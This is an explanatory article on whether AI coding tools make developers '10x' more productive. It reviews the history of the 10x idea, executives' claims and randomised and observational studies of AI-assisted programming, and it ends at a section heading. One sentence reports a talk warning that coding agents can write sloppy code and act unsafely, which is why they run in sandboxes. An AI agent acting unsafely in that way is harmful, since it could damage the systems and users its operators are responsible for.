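# The 10x developer claim and whether AI can multiply the productivity of a whole workforce

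## What does "10x developer" mean, and what is claimed for AI?

A "10x developer" is a programmer who supposedly does ten times the work of another programmer. The phrase is decades older than AI coding tools. In *Explaining tech's notion of talent scarcity*, Asparouhova traces the idea at least as far back as a 1968 study that accidentally found large differences between programmers, and credits Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*, with spreading it. Since 2025, a number of executives have claimed that AI can turn ordinary developers into 10x developers, and some of them promise this for a company's entire engineering staff. Whether they are right depends on what is measured, and at which stage between a customer's request and a working product.

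### From a request to a feature in use

For example, customers of an online shop may keep requesting a button that repeats an earlier order. A product manager, who decides what the software should do, judges whether the button is worth building and writes a specification of what it does, including what happens when an item has sold out or its price has risen. A developer then writes the code or gives the specification to a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks over many steps, with or without a person watching. The developer saves the work along the way in commits, which are sets of changes to the code, each with a short description.

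Before customers see any of this work, the developer gathers the commits into a pull request, a set of code changes that others must check before it joins the shared code. In code review, a colleague or an automated reviewer reads the pull request, asks questions and often sends it back for revision. After approval, the changes join the shared code, and the company puts them into a release, a version of the software that it makes available to users. Customers then press the button or ignore it. A few may find that it orders the wrong size, and the developer then has to do rework, which means correcting work that was thought to be finished.

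The later steps remain even when people write no code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a talk by Brian Yang of OpenAI about building ChatGPT's advertising product in six weeks with the company's Codex agents and no human-written code. Yang spent a good part of the talk on checking: layers of tests, sandboxes (closed-off environments where an agent can do little damage) and pull request reviews in batches. Yang also warned that agents can write sloppy code and act unsafely, and advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

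### Ten times what, and compared with whom?

"Ten times" needs a quantity and a baseline, and people who use the phrase often supply neither.

"10x" can refer to any of four quantities. Speed on a task is how quickly a developer finishes a given job, such as the code for the button. Individual output is the number of lines, commits or pull requests that one person produces in, say, a week. Delivered output is what the whole organisation releases. Value is what users get out of it. An increase in one need not increase the others. A developer who codes the button in one hour rather than ten may spend the nine hours saved in meetings, and a company can release ten buttons that nobody uses.

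A developer can even produce more value while writing less code. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *How AI can make you a 10x professional* (2025) that the original 10x engineers "don't write code 10 times faster". According to Ng, they choose a better structure for the system, spot problems sooner, and may find a way to do in 100 lines what would otherwise take 10,000. Measured in lines, that is a hundredth of the work. Asparouhova found that people in the industry variously use "10x developer" to mean someone who writes code ten times faster, understands what the product needs ten times better, makes the team ten times more effective, or is ten times as good at finding and fixing faults. Coding speed is the easiest of these to measure, but according to Ng it isn't what makes someone a 10x engineer.

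The baseline matters just as much. Suppose five developers finish 1, 3, 3, 3 and 10 comparable tasks in a month. The best does ten times the work of the worst, but only two and a half times the average, which is 4. If all five then get a tool that doubles their output, the best still does ten times the work of the worst, although everyone is a "2x developer" compared with before. The old phrase compares one person with another, while most claims about AI compare the same person with and without the tool. Those claims need a multiplier, which is output with the tool divided by output without it, for a stated person or group and a stated measure.

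A software developer who blogs as Jan (2026) showed in *100x Developers* that a multiplier depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A complete beginner who builds a website with AI gains enormously, Jan wrote, because the beginner would have needed so long without it. Small jobs can also produce large multipliers. If AI finds the cause of an unreliable test in ten minutes and a person would have taken almost three hours, the multiplier is close to 18. Sustaining such a rate is harder. At 100x, three days would yield 300 days of work, more than the roughly 260 working days in a year.

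Jan bets that most people who claim tenfold gains work alone on a small codebase with few users, and measure their output in lines of code or pull requests. Jan feels five to ten times as productive on personal projects, but thinks a product team in a company should be very happy with a doubling. These are one developer's impressions, unsupported by measurements. Still, developers working in the conditions Jan describes have no product manager, no compulsory review and hardly any customers, so they skip nearly every step after the coding.

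### What executives have claimed

Ng's letter of 5 February 2025 in The Batch (2025), DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, is among the more careful statements. It takes the average engineer as the baseline and compares "impact", the measure closest to value. Ng predicts that AI will also produce "10x professionals" in marketing, recruiting and financial analysis, because people who can direct several AI tools will do the job differently. A marketer might run many more experiments, for instance, rather than write posts faster. Ng grants that some jobs have a ceiling, since a supermarket cashier can't get shoppers out of the door ten times sooner and a doctor can't make patients heal ten times faster. So far, Ng had informally observed "if not yet 10x impact, then easily 2x impact" in a few roles.

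Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, went further two months later. In a memo to staff, which he also posted publicly, he praised colleagues who contribute ten times "what was previously thought possible" and wrote that the tools had now become 10X themselves. He said many of these colleagues use AI "to get 100X the work done", but gave no measure of work and no supporting figures. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, used a much smaller number when he defended the company's AI bills to the venture-capital firm First Round. He said that if an engineer spends $1,000 a month on AI and becomes 10 per cent more productive, the company has a bargain.

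Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, applied the tenfold figure to a whole workforce in a keynote speech on 16 March 2026. He imagined giving every engineer at the company an annual budget of AI tokens worth about half their base pay, "so that they could be amplified ten X" (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). Tokens are the units in which AI companies meter the text their models process, and NVIDIA sells the hardware that produces them, so Huang has an interest in large budgets. Willingness to pay for tokens is also poor evidence for a multiplier near ten, because an employer who pays half as much again for an engineer roughly breaks even if that engineer produces 1.5 times as much.

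In November 2026, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, warned that teams using AI effectively could produce up to ten times the output of other teams, according to IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026). The baseline here is other teams, so not every team can have this advantage. If the slower teams catch up, the gap closes, whatever happens to total output.

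Some companies now require their staff to use AI. Lütke's memo, which Fortune (2025) reported on that April, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". Shopify added questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews, and teams that want more staff must first show why AI cannot do the work. The search company Perplexity made AI coding tools "compulsory" for its engineers in the same year, according to Entrepreneur's *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools*. At least one other software company has set a goal of doubling output.

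Brian Armstrong, chief executive of Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, heard that it might take several quarters to get the company's engineers started on two AI coding assistants. He gave them until the end of the week to set up the tools, though he did not yet ask them to use the tools daily. He then held a Saturday meeting for those who had not complied and fired the ones without a good reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*, 2025).

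Armstrong also said that AI wrote about a third of Coinbase's code, and that the goal was half by the end of the quarter. How much this raises the total volume of code depends on how much people still write. If they write as much as before and AI adds the rest, a share of one third means 1.5 times the volume, one half means twice, and 90 per cent means ten times. If people write less because AI writes more, the volume may not rise at all.

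In May 2026 Armstrong cut 14 per cent of Coinbase's staff, about 700 people, and wrote of engineers who "ship in days what used to take a team weeks", as quoted in The Block's *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn*. This is a claim about delivered output, so it goes further than a claim about the share of code AI writes. The layoffs add little support for it. Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026) notes that Armstrong's memo gave market conditions as the first reason, and that the evidence on such cuts points to a mixture of automation, cost-cutting and market pressure.

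### From one person's gain to a company's

These statements mix a weak claim, that some people become ten times as productive on some tasks, with a strong claim, that a whole workforce delivers ten times as much.

A few good cases are enough to support the weak claim, and executives can supply them. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that AI tools had cut the time for an experiment from three or four days to one hour. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a multiplier of 24 to 32. In slides for a Stanford course in autumn 2025, Ng distinguished prototypes (trial versions that show whether an idea works) from software that a company must write and maintain for real users. The slide gives two figures, "50% faster?" and "10x faster!", and the second evidently refers to prototypes. Ng told the students to build twenty prototypes and see which works.

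Such cases can't establish the strong claim, however many there are, because it also depends on how individual gains combine. Those gains could simply add up. For example, ten developers who each build one website a month for separate clients build ten in total. If three of them become ten times as productive and the other seven don't change, the group builds 37 a month, or 3.7 times as many. If all ten become ten times as productive, so does the group.

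Gains could also multiply one another, if each person's work makes everyone else's more valuable. Suppose the value of an app is the quality of its design times the quality of its code times the quality of its testing. Improving each by 20 per cent raises the app's value by about 73 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). Lütke's "100X" has this form, with a tenfold colleague times a tenfold tool. But halving the quality of the testing would also halve the app's value, however good the code is.

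The slowest step can also cap the gain. Suppose a company's developers write ten pull requests a week and their colleagues have time to review twelve. Coding is the bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole process. If coding becomes ten times faster, developers write a hundred pull requests a week, but reviewers still clear only twelve. Coding output rises by 900 per cent and delivered output by 20 per cent, so the pass-through, the share of a gain at one step that appears in the final output, is about 2 per cent.

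Tomasz Tunguz, who founded the investment firm Theory Ventures, doubts that individual gains from AI add up within companies today. In DevOps Paradox's *Does AI Make Companies More Productive?* (2026), a podcast episode from October, he argued that most AI is "single player", meaning that each person gets faster in isolation but nobody has improved the system as a whole. Viktor Farcic, another speaker on the episode, agreed that individuals are much more productive but questioned whether the gain survives the handoffs between them. Tunguz put the typical gain in the studies he had seen at 20 to 50 per cent, with 150 per cent at the high end. A tenfold multiplier is a gain of 900 per cent, so on those figures most individuals fall far short of it even before any losses in handoffs.

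### Two ways of measuring the effect

Testimony from enthusiasts cannot show which of these patterns is right, because the developers and firms that adopt AI first may well have been faster than others already. Researchers have two main ways to deal with this problem.

A randomised trial assigns the tool to developers or tasks at random. This makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the tool. The method works best for individuals and short tasks. Few companies would let a lottery decide whether they use AI, and within a single company one group can affect the other's results. If developers with AI flood reviewers with pull requests, colleagues without it also wait longer for reviews, and comparing the two groups won't reveal that shared delay.

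A staggered difference-in-differences study compares firms that adopt a technology at different dates. The researcher takes the change in an early adopter's output and subtracts the change over the same months in firms that have not adopted yet. If the early adopter goes from 100 releases to 130 while the late adopters go from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is 30 minus 10, or 20 releases. Each late firm provides another before-and-after comparison when it adopts.

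Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied this design to 718 firms and 300 million work events, including coding activity, entries in task trackers and calendar appointments. These data let them follow work from individual developers to the firm's output, and they found that gains in coding did not fully carry through to that output. The design assumes that early and late adopters would have followed parallel trends without AI, which no one can check directly. If a firm hires forty engineers in the month it adopts a coding agent, the assumption fails, and the agent's estimated effect will include some of the engineers' work.

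## Are some programmers really ten times as productive as others?

Some programmers do finish a task ten times as fast as others, but gaps that large mostly appear between the fastest and slowest people in a group. In experiments where everyone does the same small task, a very good programmer is about two to four times as fast as an ordinary one. The 1968 study that started the idea was designed to answer a different question.

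### An experiment about terminals

In the mid-1960s many computer centres were deciding whether to let programmers work online. An online programmer typed at a terminal and got a reply almost at once, while an offline programmer handed in a job and waited for the result. Online systems cost more, but their supporters argued that they saved enough programmers' time to make up for it. Sackman, Erikson and Grant tested this argument at the System Development Corporation, a contractor to the US Department of Defense, in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (1966). Most people cite the study by the date of its journal version, January 1968.

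Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs. "Algebra" had to work out the value of equations that a user typed in, and "Maze" had to find the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Each programmer then debugged one program online and the other offline, where every run took two hours to come back. They found and fixed faults until the program handled a standard set of test inputs without errors. Online debugging took an average of 34.5 hours for Algebra and 4 hours for Maze, compared with 50.2 and 12.3 hours offline.

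The differences between people were far larger. One programmer took 170 hours to debug Algebra and another took 6, a ratio of 28:1. The ratio was 26:1 for debugging Maze, 16:1 for writing Algebra and 25:1 for writing Maze. Sackman and colleagues called these differences perhaps their most important practical finding. They also warned that the study was small and exploratory, and that nobody knew whether the two tasks were typical of programming.

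The 28:1 ratio compares people who worked in quite different ways. Dickey went back to the original data in *Programmer Variability*, a 1981 letter to an engineering journal. The programmer who took 170 hours had worked offline and in machine language, the computer's own instructions, while the one who took 6 hours had worked online and in a high-level language, which is closer to algebra. The recorded hours also included the time offline programmers spent waiting for results.

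How much of the gap remains depends on how these differences are removed. Dickey attributed a range of only 5:1 to the programmers themselves. In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) first separated the online from the offline sessions, which cut the largest ratio to 14:1, and then excluded the people who had used machine language, which cut it to 9.5:1. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen added up each person's coding and debugging time and compared people only within groups of four or five who had worked under the same conditions. On average across these groups, the slowest person took about four times as long as the fastest, whereas Prechelt reported the largest gap. Adding the two times together can also narrow the gap, because someone who is slow at debugging may make up time in coding.

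### How the number became advice for managers

These corrections came too late to stop the original figure from spreading. Dickey found that a panellist had mentioned it at a NATO conference on software engineering in October 1968, that the trade press picked it up from the conference report, and that further articles copied it from there. Many sources that seem independent therefore rely on data from the same twelve people.

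Fred Brooks drew on the study in *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he put the average ratio between the best and worst programmers' productivity at about 10:1. He concluded that a programmer earning $20,000 a year may well be ten times as productive as one earning $10,000, although the experiment's results include nothing about pay. Gergely Orosz quotes the passage in *The “10x engineer”*.

Brooks went on to propose a "surgical team", an idea he took from the software engineer Harlan Mills. One excellent programmer would design and write the software, as a surgeon performs an operation, and nine people would assist, including a less experienced deputy, a tester, a toolmaker, an expert on the programming language and two secretaries. Sackman and colleagues had been more concerned with poor performers. They pointed out that one poor performer can use up as much time as 5, 10 or 20 good ones,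 and wanted tests that would identify such people. But neither course grades nor a written programming test predicted how a second group, of nine trainees, would perform.

### McConnell against Bossavit

Steve McConnell, who wrote the programming handbook *Code Complete* and heads the training company Construx, calls the tenfold figure "one of the most replicated results in software engineering research" in *What Does 10x Mean?*, a chapter of the book *Making Software*. In Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, he grants that the 1968 study had flaws but maintains that its data still show a gap of more than ten to one after accounting for them. That is hard to reconcile with the reanalyses, which put the gap between 4:1 and 9.5:1. McConnell also lists eight later publications as confirmation.

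Laurent Bossavit traced such citations to their origins. He told the software company Glitch that he would have loved the claim to be true, but that much of the research relied on very small groups that were not especially representative. Guzdial, who teaches computing, summarises Bossavit's other objections in *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?* Some researchers measured time and others measured lines of code, so their results can't confirm one another. Bossavit called the claim "not even wrong" and proposed dropping the question. Guzdial adds that none of the studies controlled for training, so they may have compared veterans with newcomers.

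McConnell went through the studies again in reply and stands by them in *Origins of 10X*. In the passage Guzdial quotes, he says that they cover hundreds of professional programmers and give ratios from about 5:1 to about 25:1. Greg Wilson, a co-editor of *Making Software*, sided with McConnell in *McConnell Responds to Bossavit* (2011), partly because Bossavit had admitted that he hadn't read all the literature. In *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), however, Wilson writes that good programmers are not ten times as productive as average ones, though about four times is reasonable.

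McConnell's evidence shows that large differences keep turning up, but several of his figures are well below ten. When seven teams carried out the same project, their effort varied by 3.4 to 1. His most striking case compares two spreadsheet programs from around 1990. Microsoft's Excel team wrote about 13,000 lines of code per person per year and the Lotus 1-2-3 team about 1,500, a ratio of more than eight. However, as Ng's view of 10x engineers implies, more code does not necessarily mean more product. If each spreadsheet counts as one finished product, the ratio falls to about five, because Lotus spent 260 staff years and Microsoft 50.

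He is more convincing about the people these studies leave out. In several experiments, about a tenth of the participants never finished the task, and the researchers dropped them from the data. An employer has to wait for these people or give their work to someone else, so in this respect the published ratios are too low.

### Why best-to-worst is a poor statistic

Prechelt mainly objects to comparing the slowest programmer with the fastest. A larger group is more likely to include somebody extremely slow, so the ratio between the two grows with the size of the group even if programmers in general are no more varied. The ratio also depends on just two people, either of whom may have had a bad week. Prechelt prefers to divide a group into a faster and a slower half and compare the middle person in each.

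Prechelt analysed work times from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, with 614 participants in all. The middle person of the slower half typically took about twice as long as the middle person of the faster half, and the gap was larger for tasks that involved writing a program from scratch. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, whose work McConnell counts as confirmation of the tenfold claim, gave 166 professionals from 35 organisations the same task and found a ratio of 1.9 between the two halves.

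Jørgensen, a researcher at the Norwegian institute Simula, analysed four newer data sets in which developers worked alone on the same tasks, 21 in all. The largest set covers 494 developers who each wrote the same ten programs in a training course. On every task, most developers were fairly close in productivity and a few were far ahead. Depending on the task, a developer at the 90th percentile was between 1.3 and 6.5 times as productive as one at the 10th.

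A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, fit the data best for about half of the tasks. This pattern arises when many factors, such as skill and motivation, multiply one another. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is close to the spread in Jørgensen's data, each standard deviation above the median multiplies productivity by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and each one below divides it by 1.65.

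Among 12 programmers, the best is typically about 1.63 standard deviations above the median and the worst equally far below. They are therefore 3.26 standard deviations apart, and the ratio between them is 1.65 to the power of 3.26, or about 5. Among 100 programmers from the same population, the distance is about 5 standard deviations and the ratio is about 12, even though the standard deviation is the same.

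| People in the group | Best compared with median | Best compared with worst |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 3.5 times | 12 times |
| 1,000 | 5 times | 26 times |

So a company with 100 programmers can truthfully report that its best is more than ten times as productive as its worst, even though its best is only about 3.5 times as productive as the median. On the same assumptions, only about one programmer in 500,000 would be ten times as productive as the median, though this figure is rough because nobody has enough data to check the distribution that far out. Still, an AI tool that multiplied a median developer's output by ten would put that developer well ahead of the best of a thousand unaided colleagues.

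### Are the slow ones slow or the fast ones fast?

William Nichols of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute was the first to study the 494 developers. He wrote in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) that most of the differences came from a few very low performances. Jørgensen, using this and other data, stressed the few very high ones. Both can be right, because the result depends on whether one measures hours or output.

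If three programmers need 10, 20 and 40 hours for the same task, the slowest takes 20 hours longer than the middle one, while the fastest takes only 10 hours less. In a 40-hour week, however, they can complete four, two and one of these tasks, so the fastest completes two more than the middle one and the slowest only one fewer.

Jørgensen concludes from this that a company hiring someone for one fixed job saves most by avoiding the slowest candidates, as Sackman and colleagues recommended. For permanent staff, whom the company pays for a year of work rather than a finished task, Jørgensen sees more to gain from finding the fastest, as Brooks advised.

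### The person, the task or the company

Some of the difference between developers on one task does not carry over to other tasks. In two of the data sets, the same developers had done several tasks, so Jørgensen could separate the sources of variation. After he allowed for the difficulty of the tasks, a little over a third of the variance came from developers doing relatively well on one task and badly on another. Some of this is luck, and some may be because different tasks suit different developers. Removing this variation lowers the standard deviation in the example above from 0.5 to 0.4, and the typical gap between the best and worst of 12 people from 5 times to less than 4.

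Experience explains little of the variation, since developers in the same two data sets with more years in the job were no more productive than the others, and if anything slightly less so. The choice of tasks and participants has a clearer effect, because harder tasks widen the gap between developers and careful selection of participants narrows it. A researcher could therefore get a high ratio by giving a difficult problem to a large, mixed group.

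The company matters too, but it is hard to say how much. In an earlier study, Jørgensen gave the same specification to six carefully chosen software companies, and the most productive was 18 times as productive as the least. With six companies and one project each, no one can tell whether the firm or the people it assigned made the difference. McConnell reports that good programmers tend to cluster in certain organisations, which would produce the same pattern. In *I believe in the 10x engineer, but*, the software engineer Erik Bernhardsson suspects that most of the tenfold difference comes from the team and the company. He thinks an engineer who excels in one team could easily do half the normal amount in another.

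Figures from actual workplaces are rare. The most impressive that Jørgensen cites come from a single company, where almost 200 programmers worked on the same application over 12 years. The most productive quarter of them completed 77 per cent of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as the rest. However, not all of the programmers worked on the application full time, so part of the gap is due to differences in hours worked.

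Counts of this kind can also make the wrong person look productive. Orosz notes that someone may look like a 10x developer because they have spent many years at a firm that everyone else soon leaves, or because they keep knowledge of an obscure system to themselves. Others quickly write code that their colleagues later struggle to change.

A valuable programmer can also get a poor score. In *The Worst Programmer I Know*, the consultant Dan North described how a bank began to score individual developers by "story points", a rough measure of the work they delivered. One colleague came out as "measurably unproductive", and North fought to keep him in the team. Bernhardsson's arithmetic suggests how someone with a poor score can be valuable, since an engineer who makes ten others twice as productive adds the output of ten engineers, even without writing any code.

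### Who owns the software?

Even a programmer who is ten times as fast as a colleague may not make much difference to what a company delivers. In her essay *In Praise of “Normal” Engineers*, Charity Majors, the chief technology officer of the software company Honeycomb, accepts that such programmers exist. But she doubts that their speed can be a fixed personal quality, because programming consists of many different skills. She writes that she may once have been a 10x database engineer but is certainly not one now.

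Her main argument is that teams, rather than individuals, own software. The team has to test, review, release and maintain the code as well as write it, and everyone's code takes the same route to the user. Suppose that route takes five hours, and one engineer writes a change in ten hours and another in one. Their changes reach users after 15 and 6 hours, so a tenfold difference in coding speed becomes a 2.5-fold difference in delivery time.

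Majors also considers it risky to depend on a star, because an engineer who looks after a piece of software alone may fall ill or leave. She accepts the risk at a start-up, where being too slow is the greater danger, but wants a growing company to hand its software over to teams. She thinks the best engineering organisations are those where people of ordinary ability can get good work done.

Some readers of the article objected. One, a former manager at IBM's Watson laboratory, replied that companies that treat everyone as replaceable push their best engineers to hold back or leave, perhaps for a competitor. Brikman (2013) had earlier defended the 10x developer in *the 10x developer is not myth*, asking whether star athletes, artists and writers are a myth as well.

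Bernhardsson replies that some engineers build things an average engineer could not have built in any amount of time, so a multiplier of 10, or even 1,000, makes little sense for them. He compares this to chess, where no number of ordinary eight-year-olds playing as a team would beat a grandmaster. Alan Eustace, then a vice-president at Google, made a similar point when he valued a top engineer at 300 times the average or more. He said that single individuals started many of Google's services, including Gmail and Google News. Guzdial points out that Eustace's claim is about value, and that such people may contribute business insight rather than more code.

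One of Jørgensen's data sets offers some support for a threshold of this kind. On its hardest task, only 15 of 100 professional developers delivered a solution of acceptable quality. Those 15 were almost equally fast, with a ratio of only 1.26 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, but that ratio leaves out the 85 who failed and so understates how much the developers differed. The tasks in that set were short, however, averaging 8 to 40 minutes, and some of those who failed might have succeeded with more time or a colleague's help.

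Such people can determine whether a product gets built at all, which Majors's argument about delivery doesn't cover. Her argument does apply once the product has users, because a company can't leave a service like Gmail to the one person who started it.

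## How much more does one developer get done with AI?

Most measurements from late 2025 and 2026 find that AI raises a developer's output by between a few per cent and 40 per cent. Developers themselves estimate that their output comes closer to doubling. Tenfold gains occur only on single tasks, usually ones that the developer picked because AI does them well.

The first trials tested code completion, in which a tool suggests the next lines while the developer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an early completion tool, took 56 per cent less time, so they could have written about 2.3 servers while the others wrote one. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers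 a more complex task and found that AI cut the time taken by about 21 per cent, though with a wide margin of error.

Both trials used a single task set by the researchers, and programs like a basic web server appear many times in AI models' training data. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments in real workplaces. Among the 4,867 developers, AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). But the number of completed tasks can also rise because developers split one piece of work into two.

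### Slower, but convinced of the opposite

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which splitting tasks would not make developers look more productive. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

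Tasks took an average of 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24 per cent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts had predicted larger savings, with economists forecasting 39 per cent and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, so they weren't poor judges of time in general. AI's contribution is harder to judge, because nobody does the same task both with and without it and compares the times. In screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Some of them found the work less effortful,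 and could easily have mistaken that for working faster.

The setting was demanding for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, had strict standards, and followed unwritten conventions that the tools of early 2025 had no information about. Developers also lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues point out that AI could still greatly speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code.

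### When developers refuse to work without AI

A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less. The results don't rule out zero effect for either group, since the confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

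Becker, Rush and colleagues distrust both figures, mainly because some people and tasks are missing from the data (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. These developers probably had the most to gain from AI, so their absence makes the measured effect too small.

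Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers METR surveyed also withheld from the trial some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours either way. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, so the developer is 1.9 times as productive with AI. If the developer withholds the one long task, the trial will show no effect.

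METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. That probably drove away more enthusiasts and lowered the result further, even though lower pay doesn't change how fast anyone works with AI. The pay cut also makes the refusals weaker evidence of how useful AI had become. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI is too short, which again makes AI look less useful than it is.

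Developers' time is hard to record when they use coding agents, because they can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. Counting the whole wait as time spent on the first task makes AI look too slow, while forgetting the many short interruptions makes it look too fast. Nobody knows which error is more common. A separate analysis by METR (2026) suggests that trials of one task at a time understate the gain, because they leave out what several agents achieve together.

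Two further problems could make the measured effect of AI too high or too low. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed with AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. Others chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, so the hours saved may not mean more value.

On balance, METR thinks its raw figures are probably a lower bound. Its *Progress Report* (2026) credits newer models with "material acceleration", but the trial can't show how large it is.

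*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), tries to estimate what the missing data might add. It found that AI saved 6 per cent of the time overall, 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. If half the data were missing and resembled these high cases, the overall saving would be about 20 per cent. Tenfold speed requires a saving of 90 per cent, as when a task takes 2 hours instead of 20. The tasks developers submitted cannot show how many tasks like that they held back.

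### The same developer in different weeks

Microsoft's researchers avoided the refusals by observing people who already used AI as they liked. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 of the company's software engineers through 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Their model multiplies factors for the engineer, the calendar week, the hours spent coding and browsing, and the use of Copilot to get the expected number of completed pull requests.

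Engineers completed 21 per cent more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same hours of coding and browsing. The increase was 39 per cent in weeks of moderate use and 40.5 per cent in the heaviest weeks, so going from moderate to heavy use added little.

The 40 per cent gain applies to less than a quarter of all weeks. In about a third of all weeks, engineers did not use Copilot at all. If the weeks were otherwise alike, the average gain over all of them would be about 23 per cent.

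Engineers may use more AI in weeks that would have gone well anyway, which would exaggerate its effect. Heilman and colleagues tested several versions of this explanation. A deadline that drove the whole team would also have raised teammates' output, but their completed pull requests rose by only 1 or 2 per cent in the same weeks. If engineers had just cut their work into smaller pieces, small pull requests would have increased most, but those that touched seven or more files rose by 70 per cent. The tests can't rule out that engineers used more AI when their problems were easier or they were unusually motivated. The estimate could also be too low, because the model holds working time constant and so leaves out any hours that AI freed for further work.

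Newer tools seem to have added to this gain. Early in 2026, Microsoft's engineers began using coding agents that run from the command line, a window for typing instructions to the computer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared engineers who used the agents in the second week of January with a forecast based on colleagues who never did. The early users merged 24 per cent more pull requests, or proposed changes to the shared code, than forecast, and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. Microsoft had offered its engineers older Copilot tools for years, so the 24 per cent measures only what the agents added. But the early users chose to start early, and they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways that affected the result. Microsoft also sells Copilot, and its employees wrote both studies.

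Engineers produce only modestly more code when they spend more on AI. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tracked 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks in the summer of 2026. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10 per cent more commits. At that rate, ten times the tokens would go with about 35 per cent more commits, far short of the tenfold amplification that Jensen Huang hopes to buy with token budgets. However, the engineers chose how much to spend, so the figure may not predict the effect of an imposed budget.

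Larger increases are possible under pressure. Agarwal and colleagues mention one company that set a goal of doubling its merged pull requests and reached it. But all these studies count changes to code, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that developers who write much more code with AI don't increase their releases of new software by as much.

### What developers believe they gain

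In a survey METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers, estimated how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median estimate was 2 times for March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3 times for March 2025. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Two other wordings of the question, such as how many copies of yourself without AI your team would need to replace you, gave medians between 1.4 and 2. When METR asked about speed instead of value, the median was 3.

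METR has several reasons to doubt these answers. Participants in its first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported smaller gains than any other group.

METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two and concluded that both had overstated the change. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The other four cases were doubtful or lacked enough detail to assess.

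Developers in another survey reported much smaller gains. In *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 415 software practitioners about five aspects of productivity, including satisfaction, volume of activity and collaboration. Frequent AI users scored slightly higher than others on four of the five, but the typical score on every aspect fell in the "no change" range. One respondent said that AI does 70 per cent of a job within minutes, but the remaining 30 per cent, including a thorough review, takes almost as long as the whole job used to.

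Part of the gap is probably due to the surveys asking different questions. Afroz and colleagues asked about things like the number of commits and the time spent in meetings, while METR asked people to name a multiplier. Someone who does more interesting work in the same number of commits could truthfully report "no change" to Afroz and colleagues and "twice the value" to METR.

### Why a tenfold task doesn't make a tenfold week

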